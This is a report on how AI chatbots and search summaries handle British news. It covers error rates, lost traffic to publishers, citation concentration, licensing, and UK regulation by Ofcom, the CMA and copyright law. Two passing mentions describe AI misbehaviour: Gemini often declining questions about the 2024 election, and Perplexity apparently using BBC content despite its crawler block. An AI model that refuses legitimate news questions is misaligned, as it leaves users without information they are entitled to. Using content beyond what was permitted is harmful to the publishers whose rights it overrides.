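The February test by Suzgun and colleagues is the closest match to Ofcom's survey, because it ran while Ofcom was still interviewing. ChatGPT was the tool that most people used for news, and GPT-5 got 15% of the test's multiple-choice questions wrong. In April, removing the answer options lowered chatbots' scores by 11 to 22 percentage points. With a similar drop in February, GPT-5 would have got 26% to 37% of these detailed questions wrong. By May, a newer model made false claims in 9% of its longer answers.

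A reasonable estimate is that between one in ten and one in three of ChatGPT's answers contained a factual mistake, depending on the model and the question. Many of those mistakes were probably small, such as a wrong date. The estimate is rough because both tests used the API. Suzgun and colleagues also sent their questions from the United States, where search results may differ from those in Britain, and used BBC services for other parts of the world rather than the UK edition.

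The evidence on other tools is more limited. The results for Copilot and Perplexity date from 2025, before several rounds of new models. More people see AI search summaries than use chatbots for news, but the NPR test is the only one of these studies that included them, and it covered only propaganda. Full Fact's work is the best evidence on British questions, but it gives examples rather than an overall error rate.

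Ofcom's 21% includes both occasional and frequent users, and frequent users are more likely to get an answer with a mistake even if the error rate is low. If one answer in ten contains a mistake and mistakes occur at random, someone who asks one question in a month has a 10% chance of getting an answer with a mistake, and someone who asks ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one.

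## What does the use of AI for news do to publishers?

Even a correct answer from an AI tool can reduce the income of the news provider that did the reporting. Suppose a local newspaper reveals that a hospital plans to close its maternity ward, and someone asks ChatGPT about the closure. If the answer tells them enough, they have no reason to visit the newspaper's website, where it could earn money from advertising or sell them a subscription. They may never learn which newspaper found the story. If ChatGPT takes its facts from a national newspaper's later report, it links to that newspaper instead of the local one.

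This local newspaper loses a visit and recognition, and a bigger rival takes its place. Publishers can suffer any of these losses without the others. For example, an answer that names the newspaper gives it recognition even if nobody clicks. Most of the evidence is about lost visits, and much of that concerns AI search summaries rather than chatbots.

### How many people say they click

In the Digital News Report 2026, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source. Among all respondents in the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked the question, including those who never use chatbots for news, only 4% click through from chatbots that often, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

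The 42% and the 4% are consistent because the first is a share of people who use chatbots for news and the second is a share of all people in those markets. About 9% of people there use chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is 3.8%. PPC Land presented the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which makes them look about a tenth as likely to click as they said they were.

| Share of all respondents who always or often click through | From AI chatbots | From social media |
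|---|---|---|
| 27 markets | 4% | 17% |
| UK | 1% | 9% |
| Spain | 3% | 22% |
| Argentina | 4% | 31% |
| South Korea | 8% | 16% |

South Korea has the highest figure for chatbots because more people there use them for news (14%) and more of those users say they click (56%). In Denmark, only 26% of users say they click, according to Tobitt.

In the UK, 4% of people use chatbots for news and 1% always or often click through, so about a quarter of those who use chatbots for news seem to click through regularly. Rounding alone means the share could be anywhere from 11% to 43%, and only about 80 people in the British sample use chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) also gives a figure of one in four, but for ChatGPT users in general.

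Chatbots send publishers few readers partly because few people use them for news. Chatbot users may be at least as willing to click through as people on social media. Across all 48 markets, 54% of people get news from social media and video networks. If the share was similar in the 27 markets, about three in ten people who get news this way always or often click through, compared with 42% of chatbot users. But chatbot users follow the news more closely than most, and respondents decide for themselves what "often" means.

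### What browsing records show

Browsing records suggest that people click much less than they say they do. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to Google results pages without an AI summary, but on only 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on just 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

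Some of that difference probably comes from the type of search. Google tends to show summaries for questions and longer searches, which often have a short answer that people could have read on the results page anyway. Someone who types "Guardian football" wants to go to a website, so Google has little reason to summarise anything. Google objected that the searches in Pew's study weren't typical. A fairer test would randomly hide the summaries from half of a group of users and compare how often each half clicked.

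Pew counted clicks to websites of every kind. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, says clicks on news links fall by nearly half when a summary appears. That drop matches Pew's, but people looking for news may behave differently from people looking for a recipe.

There is less measured evidence on chatbots. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, treats it as established that AI tools send publishers far fewer visitors than older platforms do. One reason is that AI tools make up a small share of web use. PPC Land, citing browsing data from the research firm Datos, reports that they accounted for less than 2% of desktop web visits in both the US and Europe in the year to March 2026. The figure excludes phones, and one visit to ChatGPT can include a long conversation that replaces several searches.

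### How much of the fall in traffic comes from AI

The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites around the world fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. The data come from Chartbeat, a company that measures website audiences. Small publishers seem to have done worse. According to PPC Land, Chartbeat data from March 2026 showed a 60% fall in their search traffic, though this may not cover the same period as the 33% figure.

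Those figures aren't specific to Britain. Similarweb's *How GenAI Is Setting the Agenda for UK Publishers* reports that news sites are getting fewer visits from unpaid search results, while the number of news questions people asked ChatGPT rose by 80% in a year. Similarweb sells this kind of data to publishers and advertisers, so it has a commercial reason to make the change sound dramatic. An 80% rise from a small base could also be much smaller than the number of visits publishers lost.

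Pew's results allow a rough estimate of how much AI search summaries could have contributed to the 33% fall. A drop from 15% to 8% is a 47% loss of clicks on searches with a summary, and Google showed summaries on 18% of searches in Pew's data. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they would have reduced total clicks by about 8% (0.18 × 47%). The loss may be larger for news searches, because Google showed summaries for 61 of the 100 news queries IPPR tried. At that rate, the loss would be about 28%.

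So the summaries could account for anywhere from a quarter to most of the fall. Both estimates are probably too high, because Google introduced the summaries in 2024 and some of their effect would already have been present at the start of Chartbeat's year. The higher estimate also assumes that real searches resemble IPPR's queries, but many people who look for news on Google just type the name of a newspaper.

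Chartbeat's figures suggest that AI answers weren't the only cause of the fall in traffic. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, fell by 21% over the same year. People scrolling through Discover haven't searched for anything, so an AI answer above the search results can't have stopped them from clicking. Google may have changed which articles or websites it favours in the feed, or people may have lost some interest in what it shows them.

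News websites were also losing users for reasons that have little to do with AI. Across the Digital News Report's markets, the share of people using news sites and apps fell from 63% in 2021 to 51% in 2026. Television news fell just as much, from 64% to 52%, which AI search summaries can't explain. Over the same period, the share who watch news videos on social media or video networks rose 14 percentage points to 69%, while the share who watch them on publishers' own sites fell 10 points to 23%.

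Interest in news has fallen especially far in Britain. In 2015, 70% of people in the UK said they were extremely or very interested in news. Tobitt reported that by 2026 this had fallen to 37%, and half the population said they sometimes or often avoided the news. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, more than halfway through that period. A publisher that has lost a third of its search visitors since 2024 has good reason to suspect Google's summaries, but it can't assume that all those readers would return if Google removed the summaries.

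### What AI users do less of

The Generative AI and News Report 2026 found that people who use AI to get information say they now use search engines and news less, and the difference is larger for search. Simon sees this as a warning to Google as well as to publishers.

A fall in searching still matters to publishers because search engines bring them readers. Someone who asks ChatGPT why rail fares have gone up might otherwise have searched Google and opened a newspaper's explainer. The newspaper would have lost a visit even if that person honestly said they had cut down on search but not on news.

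People are poor at judging how their own habits have changed, so measurements are more convincing than self-reports. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht tracked people before and after they took up chatbots. They counted someone as a chatbot user after at least one visit a week for three weeks in a row, and compared these users with people who hadn't yet started. The chatbot users' searches on traditional engines didn't begin to decline until around the twentieth week, then fell to 21.7% below their earlier average.

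Because of the delay, researchers studying new users could easily conclude that chatbots don't replace search at all. Britain may also not have seen the full effect yet, since many people there took up AI recently.

Even so, chatbots probably explain only a small part of the fall in search traffic to publishers. A YouGov survey covered in Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* found that 85% of people in Great Britain who search for information online had used a search engine in the past 30 days, and almost a third had used an AI assistant or chatbot. If a third of people had searched as much as everyone else and then cut their searches by 21.7%, total searches would fall by about 7%, well short of the 33% fall in search traffic. The effect would be larger if keen searchers were the first to adopt chatbots, as they may have been.

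These results fit Ofcom's view that intermediaries generally complement other ways of getting news, since the people Padilla and colleagues studied kept using search engines. But they searched a fifth less, and Ofcom's monthly survey can't detect that kind of partial replacement.

A newspaper would lose money if its website got fewer visits, even if it kept its readers. Advertising income depends on how many pages people open. Subscriptions also depend on visits, because people rarely pay for a newspaper they never read. Only 10% of people in the UK pay for online news.

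### Who gets the credit

A newspaper's name is at the top of every page on its own website, but in a chatbot's answer it may be in the text, in a small label beside a sentence, behind a link, or absent. Readers can easily remember the fact but forget, or never notice, who reported it.

Social media also takes visits away from publishers, but a BBC video on Facebook usually still carries the BBC's logo. Ofcom was able to ask people which providers' news they had seen on each of the main social media and video-sharing services, and BBC News was the most common answer. People would find the same question about ChatGPT much harder to answer.

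The BBC has a particular reason to care about being credited for its reporting. It carries no advertising in the UK, so it loses no advertising income there when people visit its site less. It is funded mainly by the licence fee, which households pay if they watch live television or use BBC iPlayer, and public support for the fee depends partly on people knowing what they get for it. Someone who learns about the Budget from a chatbot that rewords BBC reporting without mentioning the BBC may reasonably conclude that they don't use the BBC.

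Being credited can also hurt a publisher. AI tools sometimes add factual errors to answers that cite the BBC, and a reader who later discovers one may blame the BBC.

Some users click through to check where an answer came from, and this is a more common reason for clicking from chatbots than from search engines or social media. The main reason is still wanting more detail, but only 51% of those who click from chatbots give it, compared with 59% for search engines and 60% for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that chatbots already give their users more of the detail they want. If so, publishers will increasingly depend on visits from readers who doubt a chatbot's answer, and would get fewer readers from chatbots if the answers became more accurate.

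In *AI News Audit*, a study of how AI models handle Canadian journalism, Bridgman and Owen (2026) write that the sources an answer cites help determine which news organisations get traffic. A publisher that the answer doesn't name can't get even an occasional click from it.

### Which publishers AI tools cite

IPPR's report *AI's got news for you* contains the most detailed British evidence on how AI use for news affects publishers. Its researchers put 100 randomly generated news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google, with personalisation switched off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries, so the results for AI Overviews cover only those.

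ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* most often, in 58% of its answers, followed by Reuters, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*. It cited the *Telegraph* in 4%, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none, according to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). The *Guardian* was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC, although 77% of UK adults get news from it in a month.

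A hundred queries are enough to show large differences but not small ones. The *Guardian*'s 58% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, if the queries resemble a random sample of what people ask. If ChatGPT cited the BBC in 3% of all its answers about news, a sample of 100 could still include no BBC citations. The press release's headline that ChatGPT "draws more on GB News" than on the BBC depends on three answers that cited GB News and none that cited the BBC. There is much better evidence that ChatGPT rarely cites the BBC, because GPT-5 also hardly ever cited it in the much larger test by Suzgun and colleagues.

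*AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that a single brand received, on average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism. To judge whether that is unusual, Nielsen used the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a standard measure of how far a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the companies' squared percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. A score above 2,000 indicates a highly concentrated market.

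Squaring gives the largest brand a great deal of weight. A brand with 34% of citations adds 34², or 1,156, to the score. If nine others shared the remaining 66% equally, they would add only 484 between them, for a total of 1,640. The score would be higher if the second or third brand also had a large share.

Nielsen compared the four AI tools with the ways people in the UK reached online news in 2017. All four were more concentrated than search engines, aggregators and social media had been, and more concentrated than direct visits to news sites, where people mostly go to a few familiar names. He notes that the comparison is inexact because the 2017 data came mainly from tracking real people, while IPPR's came from test queries. A French study by Smyrnaios and Koch, using a somewhat different method, also produced a concentration score of around 2,000.

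The four tools favour different outlets, so the public as a whole sees a wider range than the users of any one tool. ChatGPT has far more news users than any other chatbot, which limits this benefit. IPPR worries that these users will get a narrower range of perspectives without realising it. The *Guardian* is on the left and the *Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail* are on the right, so the pattern in ChatGPT's sources could matter politically. But a count of links doesn't show whether the answers themselves lean to the left, since an answer about train strikes could cite the *Guardian* only for the dates.

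### Blocking, licences and the BBC

The BBC asks AI companies not to use crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, on its site. How often the BBC appears in AI answers therefore depends heavily on what that request covers and whether a company respects it.

| AI tool | Answers citing the BBC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | OpenAI appears to respect the BBC's block |
| Gemini | 0% | Publishers can refuse Gemini without leaving Google search |
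| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | The summaries use pages that Google collects for search |
| Perplexity | 36% | Perplexity cites the BBC despite the block |

Publishers have more bargaining power with Google over Gemini than over AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. A publisher can tell Google not to use its articles in Gemini and still appear in ordinary search results. When IPPR ran its test, AI Overviews drew on the same collection of pages as ordinary search, so a publisher that wanted to stay out of the summaries had to accept restrictions on how its pages appeared in search. Few could risk that. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, has asked the competition regulator to intervene.

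Perplexity may have ignored the block. A tool can also get an article's text without visiting the publisher's site, for example from a search engine's extracts or a copy on another website. IPPR's results don't show which of these explains Perplexity's citations. In 2025 the BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action for using its content without permission.

A publisher that blocks AI companies protects its work but loses visibility. IPPR describes the BBC's absence from ChatGPT as a loss to the public, since the country's most popular and trusted news outlet is missing from its most popular AI tool. If the BBC lifted its block, it would be giving its reporting to a company that doesn't pay for it. But keeping the block may not give it much leverage either. If ChatGPT can find the same facts in the *Guardian* or a Reuters report, OpenAI can manage without the BBC on most stories.

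A licence is a contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's articles, usually for payment. It may cover training a model, showing extracts in answers, or both. Press Gazette reports that Sky, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and DMGT, which owns the *Daily Mail*, have licensed content for use in generative AI.

Licences seem to help publishers appear in AI answers, but they aren't the whole explanation. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* have agreements with OpenAI, and both were among ChatGPT's four most-cited sources. But the *Guardian* did almost as well in Gemini, which its deal with OpenAI can't explain. The *Guardian* is also free to read online, so any tool can use its articles more easily than the *Telegraph*'s, most of which are behind a paywall. The *Daily Mail* appeared in none of ChatGPT's answers despite DMGT's licensing, perhaps because a deal with one AI company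 has no effect on another company's product.

Researchers could separate these influences by asking an AI tool the same kinds of questions before and after a publisher signs a deal or lifts a block. If the publisher's share of citations jumped while its rivals' coverage and paywalls stayed the same, the deal or the lifted block would be the most likely reason.

Small publishers have the least to bargain with. Ofcom has warned that smaller news providers, including some local ones, could be left behind as the largest make deals with AI companies. An AI company has little reason to spend weeks negotiating with a newspaper that covers one town, even if no other newspaper reports on the town's council. IPPR proposes collective licensing, in which many publishers negotiate together and share the payments, as songwriters do when radio stations play their music. A collective could also threaten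 to withdraw thousands of sources at once.

### The argument over payment

Publishers argue that AI companies are using their work to build products that compete with them. AI tools need new reporting to answer questions about today's news, and that reporting costs money. If AI answers reduce the income from reporting without replacing it, publishers will eventually report less, and the answers will get worse too. Owen Meredith, the News Media Association's chief executive, says trusted journalism is what "enables AI to be accurate and up to date". Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief on AI search summaries, similarly argues that fewer clicks threaten journalism's finances.

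Part of the case that AI harms publishers rests on forecasts. In a Reuters Institute survey of 280 media leaders from 51 countries, respondents expected search traffic to fall by 43% over the next three years. They know their own figures well, but they have a strong interest in the outcome, and many are negotiating with the companies they blame.

In response to IPPR, OpenAI said its products highlight sources and link to publishers, according to Digital Watch's *AI news needs 'nutrition labels', UK think tank says*. The links let readers check an answer and can give a publisher recognition, but they do little to replace lost visits if few people follow them.

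Google disputes that its summaries have caused a large loss of traffic. In August 2025 Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote that total unpaid clicks from Google to websites had stayed roughly stable over the year, and that the clicks had become more valuable because people stayed longer on the pages they opened. She didn't publish the underlying numbers. Even if she is right, publishers could still have lost traffic, because the total can stay stable while clicks shift from news sites to forums and videos. Reid also said that some sites were losing traffic while others gained it.

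Licence fees from AI companies can replace the advertising income that publishers lose when people read the news on ChatGPT instead of visiting their sites. But even if AI companies paid for every article they used, a local newspaper would still lose the chance to persuade those readers to subscribe.

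## Which British rules apply to news delivered by AI?

British law doesn't set a general standard of accuracy or impartiality for chatbots' answers about the news. Publishers have gained more protection than readers have, but so far almost all of it applies only to Google.

### One story by three routes

A television bulletin, a newspaper's website and a chatbot could all wrongly report that the hospital planning to close its maternity ward has already done so. Any of these reports could mislead a pregnant woman who lives nearby, but what she can do about it depends on where she got the news.

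The television channel has the strictest duties. Channels need a licence from Ofcom, whose Broadcasting Code requires news to have "due accuracy" and "due impartiality". "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so the bulletin would have to reflect the hospital's reasons as well as the campaigners' objections, but it needn't give them equal time. Viewers can complain to Ofcom, though complaints about BBC programmes go to the BBC first. Ofcom can order a channel to broadcast its findings, fine it or, in the worst cases, revoke a commercial channel's licence.

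Newspapers don't need a licence. Most large newspaper groups have signed contracts with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), an industry-funded regulator, and agreed to follow the Editors' Code. The code requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information and to correct significant mistakes promptly. It doesn't require impartiality, so a newspaper can campaign on its front page to save a hospital ward, as long as it distinguishes comment from fact. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* have not joined IPSO and handle complaints themselves, while some smaller publishers belong to another regulator, Impress.

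The company behind the chatbot has no licence and no news code, and no news regulator can order it to correct the answer. The general law still applies. Someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime might sue for defamation, and data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. But a wrong closing date for a hospital ward isn't about any individual, so neither law would help.

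| Route | Duty of accuracy | Duty of impartiality | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television bulletin | Due accuracy | Due impartiality | Ofcom |
| Newspaper's website | Care to avoid errors, and prompt corrections | None | IPSO, Impress or the newspaper itself |
| Chatbot's answer | None specific to news | None | Nobody, for an ordinary mistake |

These duties apply to whoever publishes the news, whatever technology they use. A newspaper that puts an AI-written summary above its own report is as responsible for mistakes in the summary as for a reporter's mistakes. But it isn't responsible for ChatGPT's summary of the same report and can't correct it, even if the newspaper's name appears beside an error.

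### The Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers many chatbots, but it deals with illegal content and material that could harm children. Companies must take proactive steps against offences such as terrorism and child sexual abuse, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). A false statement about a maternity ward is legal, so a company doesn't break the Act when its chatbot makes one.

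Whether the Act covers a particular chatbot depends on how it works. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users.
- It doesn't search multiple websites or databases to produce its answers.
- It can't generate pornographic content.

Chatbots that answer questions about today's news generally search the web, so most of them probably already count as search services under the Act. Those that rely only on their training can fall outside it, and they are much less accurate about recent events. Extending the Act to cover them would do little for accuracy, though, because it doesn't require any chatbot to give correct answers.

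The gap has also limited Ofcom outside news. Early in 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok created. It couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement from DCMS, the department responsible for media policy.

Parliament has since given ministers the power to close the gap. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin, says the Act lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from "illegal AI-generated content" and from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences.

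On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use this power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision and is asking only how to close the gap. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and DCMS plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies would have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine those that didn't up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

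The harms that ministers list include fraud, terrorist content, child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide, but not inaccurate news. Even under the new rules, the woman whom the chatbot misled about the ward would have no remedy, and Ofcom doesn't resolve individual complaints under the Act. It uses them to judge whether a service is doing enough overall, whereas in broadcasting it can rule on a single programme.

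*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes supporters of the Act who think Ofcom is too slow and cautious, and opponents who think the Act leads platforms to remove too much. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, the lawyer Lauro Fava argues that the Act is already too prescriptive and that chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would complicate it further.

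The worry about removing too much could also apply to news. A company that risks a large fine for an illegal answer, and nothing for declining to answer, has a reason to make its chatbot avoid questions about a terrorist attack or a suicide. Gemini often declined questions about the 2024 election even without such a law. The problem will be less serious if the regulations clearly distinguish reporting a crime from encouraging one.

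### Google's duties to publishers

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, has gone further than anyone else in setting rules for AI and news. On 10 October 2025 it designated Google with "strategic market status" in general search, meaning Google has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for one company, but it isn't a finding that Google broke the law.

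In January 2026 the CMA proposed a requirement to protect publishers, and it imposed the final version on 3 June. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out what Google must do. "Publishers" means anyone who puts content on the web, from recipe bloggers to the *Telegraph*.

First, Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its AI products without losing their place in ordinary search results. The rule covers training, including fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a particular job), and grounding (looking up pages to answer a particular question). For AI features in search, Google must let publishers withhold single pages or whole sections of a site. A newspaper could keep its investigations out of AI Overviews but leave its football results in.

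Google must also give publishers figures on how people use their content in these features. It must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way for readers to reach them. Only some of these duties extend to Gemini, and none apply to other companies.

| What the company must do for publishers | AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google search | Gemini chatbot | ChatGPT |
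|---|---|---|---|
| Let them withhold their pages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report how people use their content | Yes | No | No |
| Credit and link to them clearly | Yes | No | No |

The duty to credit sources covers only search, so it does not apply to Gemini, which had by far the most problems with sources in the broadcasters' 2025 study. The duty does not cover ChatGPT at all, although more Britons use it for news than any other AI tool.

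Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027, but the CMA expects important parts of the controls to be available well before then. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that Google will introduce the controls worldwide.

The figures Google must provide could help settle the argument about lost traffic. In its January proposal, the CMA suggested that Google report how often a publisher's content appeared in AI features, how many clicks it received, and the resulting click-through rate. But a newspaper still wouldn't know how many people would have clicked if there had been no summary.

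### What publishers and Google wanted

Publishers wanted more control than they got. The BBC, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*'s owner were among those that asked for separate choices about training, grounding and fine-tuning. Others wanted a separate choice for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because a publisher might feel it had to appear in the first but not the second. They argued that finer controls would make it easier to sell each use of their work at its own price.

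Google replied that separate controls for training and grounding outside search would let publishers free-ride by staying in the answers to get traffic while refusing to help train the models behind them. It also argued that a control over fine-tuning could make its systems worse at judging a page's relevance, which could harm publishers in ordinary search. It said controls for single pages would be costly and give users an inconsistent experience.

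The CMA agreed with publishers about controls for single pages and about fine-tuning. It had seen no evidence that page controls would require Google to visit websites more often, and it noted that Google already offered similar controls for other purposes. But it rejected separate choices for each AI feature because too many options could make the controls harder to use.

When publishers opt out, Google doesn't have to remove material already used to train its models. It can also still use open-source datasets, which may contain copies of articles that publishers have withheld. Many publishers objected to this, and some pointed out that the legality of such datasets is often unclear. The CMA replied that anyone can use these datasets, so they have little to do with Google's power in search.

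Some publishers, including DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, argued that Google should have to ask permission before using their work. Under an opt-out, Google can use the work of a small newspaper that never hears about the controls. Requiring permission would protect that newspaper, but could also leave many small sites out of AI answers because nobody had replied to Google.

Payment is the biggest question the CMA left open. It hopes publishers can negotiate better deals now that they can refuse. The press regulator Impress was among those who doubted this, because AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may not dare to leave them. If a single newspaper withheld its stories, Google could also summarise a rival's version of most of them.

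In January, the CMA planned to wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair terms, according to its *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). By June it was prepared to bring that work forward if necessary, partly because Google had announced in May that it would build more AI into search. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* (2026) suggests that rights holders received the decision cautiously.

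The CMA added a second requirement on 17 June. Its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. The requirement is meant to ensure that businesses are treated fairly, not that news is impartial. A summary that presented only the campaigners' side of the ward closure wouldn't obviously breach it, provided Google had ranked the pages fairly.

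### Copyright after the 2025 Act

Copyright could apply to every AI company, but it protects an article's wording, not its facts. A chatbot might therefore not infringe copyright by reporting the ward closure in its own words. The dispute is mostly about earlier steps, when a company copies articles to train a model or look up an answer. UK law has an exception for computer analysis of text, but only for non-commercial research.

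In late 2024 the government proposed a much wider exception that would have let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. The consultation drew 11,520 responses (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026).

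The dispute then delayed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as the bill went back and forth between the Commons and the Lords. The two Houses compromised, as Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) explains. The Act did not change the rules on AI training, but it required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI.

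Both came out on 18 March 2026. The government dropped its preference for an exception with an opt-out, and it won't change the law until it is confident that reform will meet its aims for the economy and the public. Commentators differ on how final this is. Compare the Cloud's *UK Government Unveils Copyright and AI Report in Major Policy Reset* (2026) describes the opt-out plan as formally rejected, while Osborne Clarke reports that all options remain open and that the government will gather more evidence on transparency, licensing and enforcement.

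The courts haven't settled whether training AI on copyrighted work infringes copyright. Many people hoped that a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, which makes an image generator, would do so. But Getty dropped many of the most interesting claims during the trial, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, so the High Court's judgment of November 2025 didn't resolve them.

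For now, publishers have a clear right to keep their pages out of Google's AI, while their rights against OpenAI depend on unsettled copyright law and any contracts they negotiate. Google complained to the CMA that this could put it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The complaint has some merit, but only Google can threaten a newspaper's place in Google's search results. The CMA regards its requirement as independent of copyright policy and will review it if the two conflict.

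### How the survey is used in media mergers

Ofcom's survey helps the government decide who may own news organisations. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, ministers can intervene in a media merger if it might leave too few independent views or too few separate owners. In February 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, intervened in a plan by DMGT, the *Daily Mail*'s owner, to buy the *Telegraph*. She asked Ofcom to report on plurality and the CMA on competition by 10 June (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026).

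In such cases Ofcom needs to estimate how much of the public's news comes from each owner. In earlier reviews, including its 2017 review of 21st Century Fox's bid for Sky, it used the News Consumption Survey to calculate a "share of references". It asked people which sources they used and how often, added up the answers, and worked out each owner's share of the total. If one newspaper had 6% of all references and another had 4%, a merger would create an owner with 10%.

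People who get news from ChatGPT often can't say whose journalism it was, so the share of references would understate the influence of the owners whose reporting ChatGPT uses. The error could be small for the *Telegraph*, which ChatGPT seldom cites, and larger for the *Guardian*.

Ofcom's *News Report* counts AI tools as intermediaries. This records how many people use them but doesn't bring them under the merger rules. Ministers can intervene when one media business buys another, but ChatGPT gained its audience without buying a newspaper or a channel. A licensing deal between OpenAI and a publisher isn't normally a merger either, even if it affects which newspaper millions of people see in ChatGPT's answers. Parliament would probably have to change the law to deal with this kind of influence.

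### Prominence for public service news

A different policy, set out in the Media Act 2024, will require certain television platforms to give public service broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer, appropriate prominence so that viewers can find them easily. Ofcom has recommended 15 connected TV platforms, which will have this duty once ministers designate them.

In July 2025 Ofcom recommended a law to make public service content "prominent and easy to find on the platforms", according to MediaCat's *UK adults spend 61 minutes per day consuming news* (2025). The government has since set out plans to give trusted news more prominence on social media and video-sharing sites. Under its *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media*, other broadcasters and YouTube channels could also become public service providers.

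These proposals centre on video and social media, and they aren't a plan to make chatbots favour the BBC. Extending them to AI would be hard because a chatbot would have to use the BBC's reporting in its answer, which affects what the answer contains as well as what people see first. A television platform, by contrast, can move an app to the front row without changing any programme, and YouTube can recommend a BBC report without rewriting it. ChatGPT also couldn't give the BBC's reports prominence unless the BBC lifted its block or agreed a licence.

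### Should AI news have standards of its own?

Labels are the mildest option. IPPR has proposed "nutrition labels" that would show which sources an AI answer about the news relied on, such as professional news organisations or academic studies. According to DCMS, the government's new AI Labelling Taskforce, chaired by Professor John Collomosse, will recommend ways to help people tell what they are seeing online and know what to trust. Its remit is AI content in general, so it may not propose anything specific to news.

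A label could help someone notice that an answer about the maternity ward came from a two-year-old article, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot had repeated the article correctly. Somebody would also have to check that the label was accurate.

Standards for sources would go further by requiring AI companies to rely on news providers that meet certain conditions. The case for them is that OpenAI's technical decisions and contracts already help determine which newspapers ChatGPT cites, and its users have no say in this.

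The case against is that someone would have to decide which providers qualify. Public service broadcasters are easy to identify because the law already defines them, but newspapers aren't licensed. An official list of acceptable newspapers would give the state a new power over the press, and a newspaper that attacked the government could reasonably worry about being removed from it. Even if Ofcom made the decisions independently, ministers or Parliament would write the rules it applied. Requiring companies to publish how their chatbots select sources would avoid an approved list, but Google has objected that disclosing in detail how its AI works could help competitors.

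Applying television's impartiality rules to chatbots would also raise practical problems. Ofcom can watch a recording of a bulletin after a complaint, but a chatbot writes a different answer for each person, in private, and may answer the same question differently an hour later. Ofcom would have to test large samples of answers and judge the overall results, much as researchers do now, and Parliament would have to decide how many errors to allow. Ofcom's AI strategy for 2026/27 includes research into trust in chatbots, according to MLex (2026), but a study of trust would not set a standard for accuracy.
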